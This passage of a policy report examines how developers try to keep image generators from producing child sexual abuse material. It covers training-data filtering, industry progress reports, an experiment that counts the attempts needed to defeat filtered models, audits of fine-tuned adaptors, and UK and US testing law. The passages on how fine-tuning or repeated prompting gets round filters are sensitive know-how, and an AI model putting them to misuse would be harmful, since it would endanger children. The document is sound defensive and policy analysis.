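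For DALL·E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company first trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category. Staff then labelled pictures that were difficult for the classifiers, and the company trained the classifiers again. It set a strict final threshold because it preferred losing harmless pictures to keeping harmful ones. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

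To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when asked for it, though OpenAI gives no figures. Filtering also had an unexpected side effect. When asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

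The filters analysed only the pictures, but OpenAI used the captions to measure their effect. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suspected that the filters had removed more pictures of women because women appear in sexualised contexts more often on the web, and because its classifiers may also have been biased.

Its remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so the developer counts each dog picture twice in training. For real pictures, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and calculated

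weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the change in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction. But weighting can only add emphasis to pictures the filter kept, so it can't restore a kind of picture the filter removed entirely.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective. This enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

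Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion 2. Its strict filter removed too many ordinary pictures of people, so the company loosened it. Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which the model still produced sexually explicit pictures. It isn't clear whether the loosened filter let too many explicit pictures through or the model learned to produce them from art and pictures of partly clothed people.

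These developers were trying to stop their models from producing sexual content in general. None of them published a test of whether filtering made it harder for the models to combine sexual content with children.

### The 2024 recommendation

Thorn and All Tech Is Human published guidelines in 2024 that cover training data containing both depictions of children and adult sexual content. Their general principle on this applies to all developers. In the detailed guidance, they ask developers to make "best efforts" to keep the two apart, but Thorn marks this measure as relevant only to open models.

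The guidelines don't explain the restriction. One likely reason is that the operator of a closed-weight model can check requests and pictures, and the guidelines recommend these checks specifically for closed models. But the developer of a closed model could follow all the detailed guidance and still train on both kinds of picture.

Thorn expects separation to have a "significant" impact, the higher of the two grades it uses. It is stricter about models that make people look younger, as film studios sometimes want, and says their training data should contain no adult sexual content. It also warns that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can make a model less capable, and that automated filters may work better on children with light skin than on children with dark skin.

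Thorn (2024) lists eleven companies that committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and two companies that provide platforms for other developers' models. Ten joined in April 2024, and one of the platform companies joined in July. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further than the general principle. It commits the company to separating children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models, not only open ones.

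### What the companies reported

The companies also agreed to publish their progress. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected their accounts for the year to April 2025. Thorn did not check what the companies told it. Amazon and Microsoft referred to reports of their own, and the two platforms said they had no training data to clean. The others described the following measures:

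| Company | What it reported doing with its training data |
|---|---|
| Metaphysic | Uses classifiers to separate sexual content from pictures of children; people also review every item |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity from image data; offers no image generator of its own |
| Anthropic | Has begun to filter adult content from web-scraped pictures; trained no image generator in this period |
| Stability AI | Filters with adult-content classifiers; has checked part of its data against lists of known abuse images |
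| Google | Uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers to remove CSAM and other exploitative content |
| Meta | Filters for CSAM, except where people have reviewed the whole dataset or the source has its own protections |
| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content |

Only Metaphysic described separating the two concepts. It makes visual effects for film studios, which supply the footage and obtain the consent of the people in it. Its staff can therefore look at every item, which a company that trains on billions of web pictures can't do.

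Metaphysic said that its classifiers for sexual content were around 95% accurate and that its age estimation was generally worse. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if 1% of a dataset is sexual, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. To judge the separation of sexual content from images of children, an outsider would need the detection rate and the false positive rate for both.

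The figure had not changed since the first progress report, Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024). According to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024), Metaphysic updated only its metrics for that report, explaining that it was raising money and had put its resources elsewhere.

Other companies may have achieved much the same separation between adult sexual content and pictures of children by removing nearly all of the adult content, even if they don't call it separation. Mistral AI's removal of nudity would achieve this if its classifiers work well, but the company did not disclose their performance. Stability AI also says it filters out adult content, but it doesn't say how much remains. It checked its data against lists of known abuse images and found none, but that check addresses only contamination, not combination.

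Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded from the initiative's first year that removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data is not enough, and that more companies need to prevent models from combining what they learn from images of children and from adult sexual content. It also warned against relying on adult-content filters to find CSAM. Offenders often produce CSAM with poor equipment and try to hide where they made it, so it may not resemble the images these filters were trained on.

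The companies therefore reported more work on contamination than on combination. They may have done more than they reported, but the public can't tell. Thorn has since moved to annual reports for companies that, it says, choose to take part.

### An experiment with filtered models

Creţu and colleagues tested the effect of removing pictures of children from the training data of image generators. They used two datasets, CC3M and the much larger LAION-Face, and for each they trained one model on the full dataset and another on a filtered version. Both models started with the same parameters and used the same training procedure, so any large difference between them should come from the filter.

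The filter, which combined a vision-language model with a caption search, removed about 27% of each dataset. Most of the removed pictures had no children in them, and an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

The researchers tried to make each model produce images of a child wearing glasses, their stand-in for CSAM. For each dataset, they used a fixed set of prompts to generate 100 images with the unfiltered model and 900 with the filtered one. They generated another 100 with each filtered model after an automated search for prompts that worked better.

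They then recruited 1,135 adults online to rate the pictures. Each person rated 12 pictures, all from the same model and the same kind of request, so that nobody would rate a picture lower for looking worse than another model's. Each picture received about five ratings on average. The raters scored how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did).

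With the fixed set of requests, and after allowing for the style and quality of the pictures, confidence was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model than for the unfiltered one, and 2.1 points lower for LAION-Face. A filter can evidently weaken a concept considerably even if it misses thousands of pictures.

### How many attempts it took

A lower success rate may not stop someone who can simply try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

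1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues counted a rating as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. They averaged all the ratings to get r, then looked for the smallest n that brought the result to 95%.

With the fixed collection of requests, it took 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model. The automated search reduced these to 9 and 7. Even the highest figure, 12 attempts, implies that someone trying to misuse a filtered model would succeed 22% to 24% of the time.

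The same formula shows how far the success rate would have to fall before repetition became a real obstacle:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small values of r, the number of attempts is roughly 3 / r. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose how long a model should withstand misuse, such as 20 years. If one attempt took five seconds, a computer could make about 126 million attempts in 20 years, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million, which is far lower than the filtered models' rates.

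The figure of 12 attempts would have been higher under a stricter standard, such as counting only ratings of 2 or 3. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests probably worked much better than others. Neither point is likely to raise the figure into the thousands.

### Older children in the pictures

The children in the filtered models' pictures looked older. In pictures that raters judged to show a child wearing glasses, the average apparent age was 7.6 years for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one, and it rose from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, the researchers estimated increases of 7.9 and 7.3 years, and about 6.5 years with the automated search.

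A likely reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, so teenagers made up more of the images of children that remained after filtering. The models may also have relied more on what they had learned from images of young adults. Filtering may therefore protect small children more than teenagers, although a picture of a 15-year-old is still legally a picture of a child.

### Whether a larger dataset makes filtering weaker

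The filtered LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the filtered CC3M model. Creţu and colleagues see this as evidence that filtering would offer even less protection at the scale of commercial datasets, because a filter with the same detection rate misses more pictures of children in a larger dataset.

They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence. The filter missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face as in CC3M, and LAION-Face had more children to begin with. After filtering, children appeared in about 2.1% of the LAION-Face pictures and 0.6% of the CC3M pictures. The task may have been easier for the LAION-Face model because its data contained a higher proportion of children, not because the dataset was larger. LAION-Face also consists of pictures with faces, which presumably helps a model draw people.

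Verma and colleagues found that a model needs up to about 600 pictures to imitate a face or a style, which gives a rough idea of how good a filter might have to be. A filter would have to find 99.6% of the pictures of children in CC3M to leave only 600. In the English-language part of LAION-5B, which has perhaps 140 million pictures of children, it would have to find 99.9996%. Even 600 might be too many, because "child" is a much broader concept than one person's face and a model can learn part of it from pictures of adults.

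Removing the pictures of children that contribute most to what a model can do might help more than detecting a larger share of all pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures those are. A picture of a football match with a child in the distance may contribute very little, in which case a filter could miss such pictures without much harm.

These findings apply to models as their developers trained them. Altering an open-weight model after its release undid most of the protection that filtering had provided, and a further test suggested that even a perfect filter would not have prevented this loss.

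### Playgrounds, mothers and women

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes everything else in them. Creţu and colleagues looked for side effects by having each model generate 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating pictures of playgrounds. Raters' confidence that its pictures showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the same seven-point scale, while the change for CC3M was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers say this is because every picture in LAION-Face includes a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

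Filtering did not make mothers harder to generate, and on CC3M it made them easier, perhaps because a model learns the word "mother" faster when the pictures don't also contain a baby. The mothers looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face, possibly because the filter removed mothers photographed with small children and left those whose children had grown up. On LAION-Face, more of the mothers also came out as paintings or dolls instead of photographs.

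Filtering had smaller effects on images prompted with "woman". The filtered models generated women as readily as the unfiltered ones, though on LAION-Face more of the images were stylised. Creţu and colleagues write in their introduction that young women also became harder to produce with this word, but their detailed results show a significant change in age only for "mother".

They also noticed, but did not measure, that the filtered models drew more mothers with head coverings. A filter can change who appears in pictures in ways its designers never considered, as OpenAI had already found with pictures of chief executives.

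To test whether wrongly removed pictures caused the side effects, the researchers trained two more models with filters that made fewer such mistakes. This helped on LAION-Face, where mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer more stylised. On CC3M it caused new problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Some side effects seem to come from losing the pictures of children themselves, so better detectors would not fix them.

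Some of the smaller differences may be due to random variation in training, because the researchers trained only one model with each filter on each dataset. Picture quality, by a standard measure, did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons, so the models had not become worse in general. But this measure is unreliable for detecting specific losses, because it averages over thousands of pictures and would barely change if a model could no longer generate playgrounds.

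### What the experiment leaves open

The models were small by commercial standards. Their images were only 256 pixels wide, and each model trained for about five days. Creţu and colleagues expect that a larger dataset would reduce the side effects, because more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering, but that it would also leave more images of children for the model to learn from.

The stand-in is probably easier to produce than CSAM, because glasses change only a small part of a face and all the people in the pictures were clothed. A filtered model might therefore need many more than 12 attempts to produce CSAM, or be unable to produce it at all. The researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm their assumption that the two tasks are alike.

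The filtering also did not affect the part of each model that interprets descriptions. Following common practice, the researchers trained only the part that removes noise and took the interpreting part ready-made from another developer. It had been trained on unfiltered web pictures and captions, so it already had a representation of the word "child". A developer who trained every part on filtered data might get better protection, but the training would cost more.

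Creţu and colleagues did not remove adult sexual content in this experiment, which is the most important gap for policy. They preferred the concept that was easier to define, which makes sense for a study because they had to measure how well the filter worked. A developer has less need for an exact definition and could remove all nudity, accepting the loss of some art and medical pictures.

The arithmetic would be similar, however. If LAION-5B has about 175 million sexual pictures, as LAION's tags suggest, a filter that found 95% of them would miss nearly nine million. Stable Diffusion 2 is the closest thing to a full-scale test, and it could still produce explicit pictures after its training data was filtered. Still, this is not a reason to prefer removing children from a general image generator's training data.

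### The case for filtering anyway

Developers have to consider people who make innocent requests as well as those who make a dozen deliberate attempts. OpenAI worried that an unfiltered model might return explicit pictures in response to an innocent request. Thorn gives the same reason for separating the two concepts. For a parent who asks once for an illustration of a girl in a garden, what matters is the chance that this one picture is sexualised.

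A training-data filter that misses some content can still prevent some accidental sexualised images of children, and it does not have to reach any particular level of effectiveness to be useful. If a service generates ten million pictures of children a day for users who want nothing sexual, and one in 100,000 comes out sexualised, that is 100 a day. A filter that halved the rate would prevent 50 of them.

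This is an argument for removing adult sexual content rather than images of children. If a developer removes only the images of children, a model asked for a girl may draw more heavily on pictures of grown women, some of them sexual. The rise in apparent age in the experiment suggests something like this could happen, though the researchers did not measure accidental sexualisation.

Filtering also means that deliberate misuse takes more attempts. Creţu and colleagues argue that a few more attempts won't deter people who are highly motivated and already break the law, and conclude that filtering offers closed-weight models "limited protection". How much the extra attempts help depends on what happens to the person between them.

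Suppose that a service catches each abusive request with probability c and immediately bars the user, and that a request it misses succeeds with probability r. The chance that the user succeeds before the service bars them is

(1 − c)r / (c + (1 − c)r)

If the service catches half of these requests and an unfiltered model succeeds 80% of the time, the user has a 44% chance of succeeding before being barred. With a success rate of 23%, close to that of the filtered CC3M model, the chance is 19%. If the service catches 90% of requests, filtering lowers the chance from 8% to 2.5%. Apart from the 23%, the inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that a barred user can't come back. But it shows why a filter that seems weak alone may be worth combining with other defences. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone and call for research on how it works with other defences.

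The formula also shows why filtering can only delay misuse of open-weight models. Nobody monitors requests on a private computer, so c is zero and the result is 1 for any success rate above zero. In its detailed guidance, Thorn thus asks for separation in the models where it was least effective in the experiment. This makes some sense, because an open-weight model may have no other layer of protection, but developers should not present filtering as making such a model safe to release.

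OpenAI's other reason for filtering strictly is that a developer who removes too much can easily teach the model the missing material later. Removing something the model has already learned is much harder and may require training it again.

However, filtering takes computing time and removes harmless pictures, over a quarter of the dataset in the experiment. It also changes how models depict groups of people unrelated to the problem. These drawbacks are a stronger argument against removing children than against removing adult sexual content, which a general image generator mostly doesn't need. Removing adult sexual content therefore seems the better first step for such a model, even though the evidence for its effect on combination is indirect. Developers who also want to respect the children in the pictures have a separate reason to remove those pictures.

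### A text model that resisted tampering

Filtering has worked better against later tampering in at least one other field. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added afterwards, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

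The difference may come from what the filters removed. Knowledge of biological threats consists of many specialised facts that a model can't easily infer from general biology. A child looks much like an adult, so an image generator trained without pictures of children can still learn most of what it needs to draw one from pictures of adults. The two studies' results are also not directly comparable, because one measured the knowledge in a model's output and the other measured what people recognised in a picture.

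The language models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with a question. An image-editing model is in a similar position when a user supplies a photograph of a child. It is unclear whether adult sexual content behaves more like specialised knowledge or more like the appearance of a child, and the answer would matter a great deal to developers of open-weight models.

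## Testing a model when the output is illegal to make

Developers usually test a safety measure by trying to make it fail. To check that a filter has left a model unable to produce a company's logo, for example, staff ask for the logo in several hundred ways and count how often it appears. If they tested for CSAM this way, they would commit a crime each time the model produced it. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even the attempt is unlawful in the United States and several other countries, whatever its purpose.

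American law is not entirely uniform, but a company whose staff made such pictures at work could hardly rely on a ruling about private possession. In England and Wales, the defence of having a legitimate reason covers possessing an indecent photograph but not making one.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’* (2025) notes that testers could also commit an offence if they inadvertently created criminal imagery. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen even to someone who asked only for ordinary pictures of girls.

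A developer that has filtered its training data therefore can't directly confirm that the filter stops the model from generating CSAM. Most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Testing the two concepts separately

One lawful method is to test the two concepts separately. Staff ask the model for clothed children in everyday scenes, such as a boy flying a kite, and record how often it draws a recognisable child. They separately ask for sexual pictures of adults, where that is legal, and count the explicit results. If the model can do both, the developer has reason to assume that it may be able to combine them through compositional generalisation.

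Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing both. A model that can't draw children can't draw sexual pictures of them, but a model that can draw both children and adult sexual content might still be unable to combine the two, as Stable Diffusion was unable to recolour pandas. Nearly every general image generator can draw children, so in practice the conclusion depends on the test for adult content. A developer that has removed such content can use this test to check directly whether the model still produces it.

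The strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts. If 1,000 attempts produce nothing explicit, then by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a developer can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 0.3% for requests like those in the test. To show that the model could withstand the 20 years of attempts in the earlier example, the developer would need about 126 million failed attempts in a row.

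### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can measure how well a model combines concepts by replacing the illegal combination with a harmless one. Testing the concepts separately doesn't measure this. Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses as the harmless combination. Researchers can generate as many of these pictures as they need and ask people to rate them.

Stand-in tests, which use harmless combinations of concepts in place of CSAM, work best for comparisons, such as between a model with a filter and the same model without it. If the filter makes no difference to any harmless combination, a developer has little reason to expect it to work on CSAM. Stand-in tests are much less reliable for predicting how many attempts it would take to produce CSAM, because the accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the two tasks resemble each other, and researchers can't measure that without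 running the illegal test.

Using several stand-ins would at least show how much the results vary. For example, a developer could test ten pairs of harmless concepts that appeared only separately in the training data. If the model combines every pair in 60% to 80% of attempts, it would be surprising if it almost never combined an eleventh pair. If the rates range from 1% to 90%, their average is a poor guide to a pair that nobody can test.

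### Inspecting a model without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to inspect fine-tuned models without generating anything. They studied adaptors (also called LoRAs), small files that store the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. If a museum fine-tuned a model on its pottery and shared the adaptor, anyone with the original model could load it to generate images of pots in that style.

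The researchers call their method Gaussian probing. Their software loads an adaptor into the original model and gives the model random noise without any description. As the model begins to remove the noise, the software records the activations, the numbers that the model calculates in its internal layers. It doesn't turn the result into a picture. It repeats the process with new noise and averages the recordings. In the simplest version, the average is

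Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(t, νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one sample of noise, m is the number of samples, T is the number of noise-removal steps and H is the set of activations recorded at step t. The result, Φ, works like a fingerprint of the adaptor. A pottery adaptor shifts the activations in a different direction from one trained on pornography, even when nobody has asked for a picture. A simple classifier can learn these differences from labelled examples.

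Those examples had to include adaptors specialised for CSAM. The researchers did not make or possess any, but tested their method through organisations with legal authority, which kept the adaptors throughout. The paper deliberately does not name the organisations or explain how they verified the adaptors, which protects security but makes the labels harder for outsiders to check. For comparison, the researchers collected around 1,000 public adaptors trained on ordinary pictures or adult sexual content.

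The tests covered three families of open-weight image generators with between 860 million and 12 billion parameters. Two used an older design called a U-Net and the largest used a transformer, the design behind most language models. The researchers divided the adaptors into five groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other four. The method identified every adaptor specialised for CSAM:

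| Model family | CSAM adaptors tested | Identified | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The bounds in the last column account for the small samples. A method that detected only 85% of such adaptors would still find all 18 about one time in 20. The bounds assume that future adaptors will resemble the ones in the study. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

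The method wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary adaptors for the two smaller families and 4.2% for the largest. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult-content adaptors, though some of these may have been trained on CSAM.

Even these low rates could produce many false alarms on a large platform. Suppose people upload 100,000 adaptors in a month and 100 are specialised for CSAM. If the method caught all 100 and had a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 others, so only one flag in 11 would be correct. A moderator would normally check a flag by running the model, but here that could be illegal. A platform could hold back flagged adaptors while it looked for other evidence, but it shouldn't treat a flag as proof that the uploader committed a crime.

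### Reading the adaptor file alone

In July 2026, researchers at AISI published a method that doesn't run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, analyse the numbers in the adaptor file. For each layer of the model, these numbers define a table of changes, ΔW. In an idealised case,

ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the change, w is the direction in which the change pushes the model's calculations, and γ is its strength. For a pottery adaptor, w would push the picture towards pottery. The software uses a standard calculation called singular value decomposition to recover that direction from each table, then joins the directions from several layers into a fingerprint. This needs much less computing power than Gaussian probing.

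The researchers trained and tested their method only on harmless adaptors. They made 300 from computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults, and trained a classifier to tell which age group each adaptor had learned. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the three groups, was 0.993. For the child group, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen child adaptor gets a higher "child" score than a randomly chosen adaptor from another group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task.

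On a wider set of 957 adaptors, which also covered subjects such as birds and textures, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the methods raised the score to at least 0.993, so each seems to detect something the other misses.

The researchers also gave the age classifier 627 adaptors unrelated to age, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. A platform would need to avoid such false matches, because most of the adaptors it hosts will be unrelated to age.

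However, an adaptor trained on school portraits would presumably get a high "child" score too, so a platform would also need a test for sexual content to distinguish it from an abusive adaptor. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee that the method would work on adaptors that combine children and sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they tested real CSAM adaptors.

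### Why these audits cannot settle the question of combination

Both methods detect deliberate specialisation. They examine what fine-tuning added to a model, not what the original model had learned from family photographs and adult pornography. If a general model could already produce CSAM by combining the two, a pottery adaptor for that model should pass both audits, because the adaptor didn't add the ability.

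MIT's announcement of the Gaussian probing study, which WebWire carried as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, is somewhat misleading. It describes the method as determining whether a model "can produce CSAM". The paper claims only that the method can detect whether someone fine-tuned an adaptor directly on such material.

Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work on a general model. One difficulty is that, to train a classifier, researchers would need many general models that they knew could produce CSAM and many that they knew could not. They can't lawfully test the models to find out, and there are far fewer general models than adaptors.

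### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has begun to create a legal route for direct tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The defence can cover testing whether a technology could create illegal material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so.

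The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. A developer that generates CSAM as a test before it is authorised has no new defence.

AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, to test models. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives the Internet Watch Foundation as an example and says a group of experts will help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. The regulations can set conditions and fees for testers, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

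The main argument for the law, given in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, is that developers can't otherwise tell when their safeguards fail or whether a remedy works. Authorised testing might also allow the decisive experiment on whether models can combine these two concepts. The regulations will determine whether the government would authorise such research as well as product tests.

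The main objection is that successful tests create illegal images. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can produce CSAM could stop after one success, but measuring the effect of a filter would require more images. Suppose filtering halves the share of attempts that produce CSAM, from 50% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 58 attempts with each of the filtered and unfiltered models, which would produce around 44 illegal images in total. Software could count and delete the images without anyone seeing them, but it would make mistakes, so someone would have to check at least a sample. According to the memorandum, there is also a risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions.

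People can also alter an open-weight model after its developer has tested it, and AISI accepts that testing original models before release can't fully prevent misuse. Section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the government to assess the merits of mandatory testing, in a written question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners had already argued that the government needed to do more.

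The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence did not come into force at the same time as the testing power. Once it is in force, organisations that hold specialised adaptors to study them may need the testing defence, although the Act has separate defences for work such as preventing or investigating crime.

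The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. Like the two audits, the offence therefore concerns deliberate specialisation. It would not normally apply to a developer whose general model could produce CSAM only by combining concepts it learned separately.

### A safe harbour in the United States

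MIT's July 2026 announcement still described generating CSAM as illegal in the United States for any purpose. A safe harbour would protect testers from prosecution if they followed set rules. The case for one is much the same as in Britain. Many of the largest AI developers are American, and a British authorisation would not protect their staff in California because it provides a defence only to British offences.

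If the law protected anyone who tested models in good faith, offenders could claim to be testing, and courts would have to judge people's motives after they had made the images. Requiring approval in advance, as the UK plans to do, would largely avoid this. But it might exclude independent researchers, who have less reason than developers to hide a bad result.

American law would also make a safe harbour harder to draft. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how US and UK law on these images differ. Congress would have to exempt testers from both CSAM and obscenity offences. States have their own criminal laws, so a federal exception might not protect testers from state prosecution unless Congress explicitly overrode those laws.

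Congress could start with a narrower exception that lets approved organisations hold specialised adaptors only to audit them. This exception would be easier to justify because the audits create no new abuse images, and it would help platforms find models that offenders had deliberately altered. Developers would still have no lawful way to test directly whether a general model could produce CSAM through combination.
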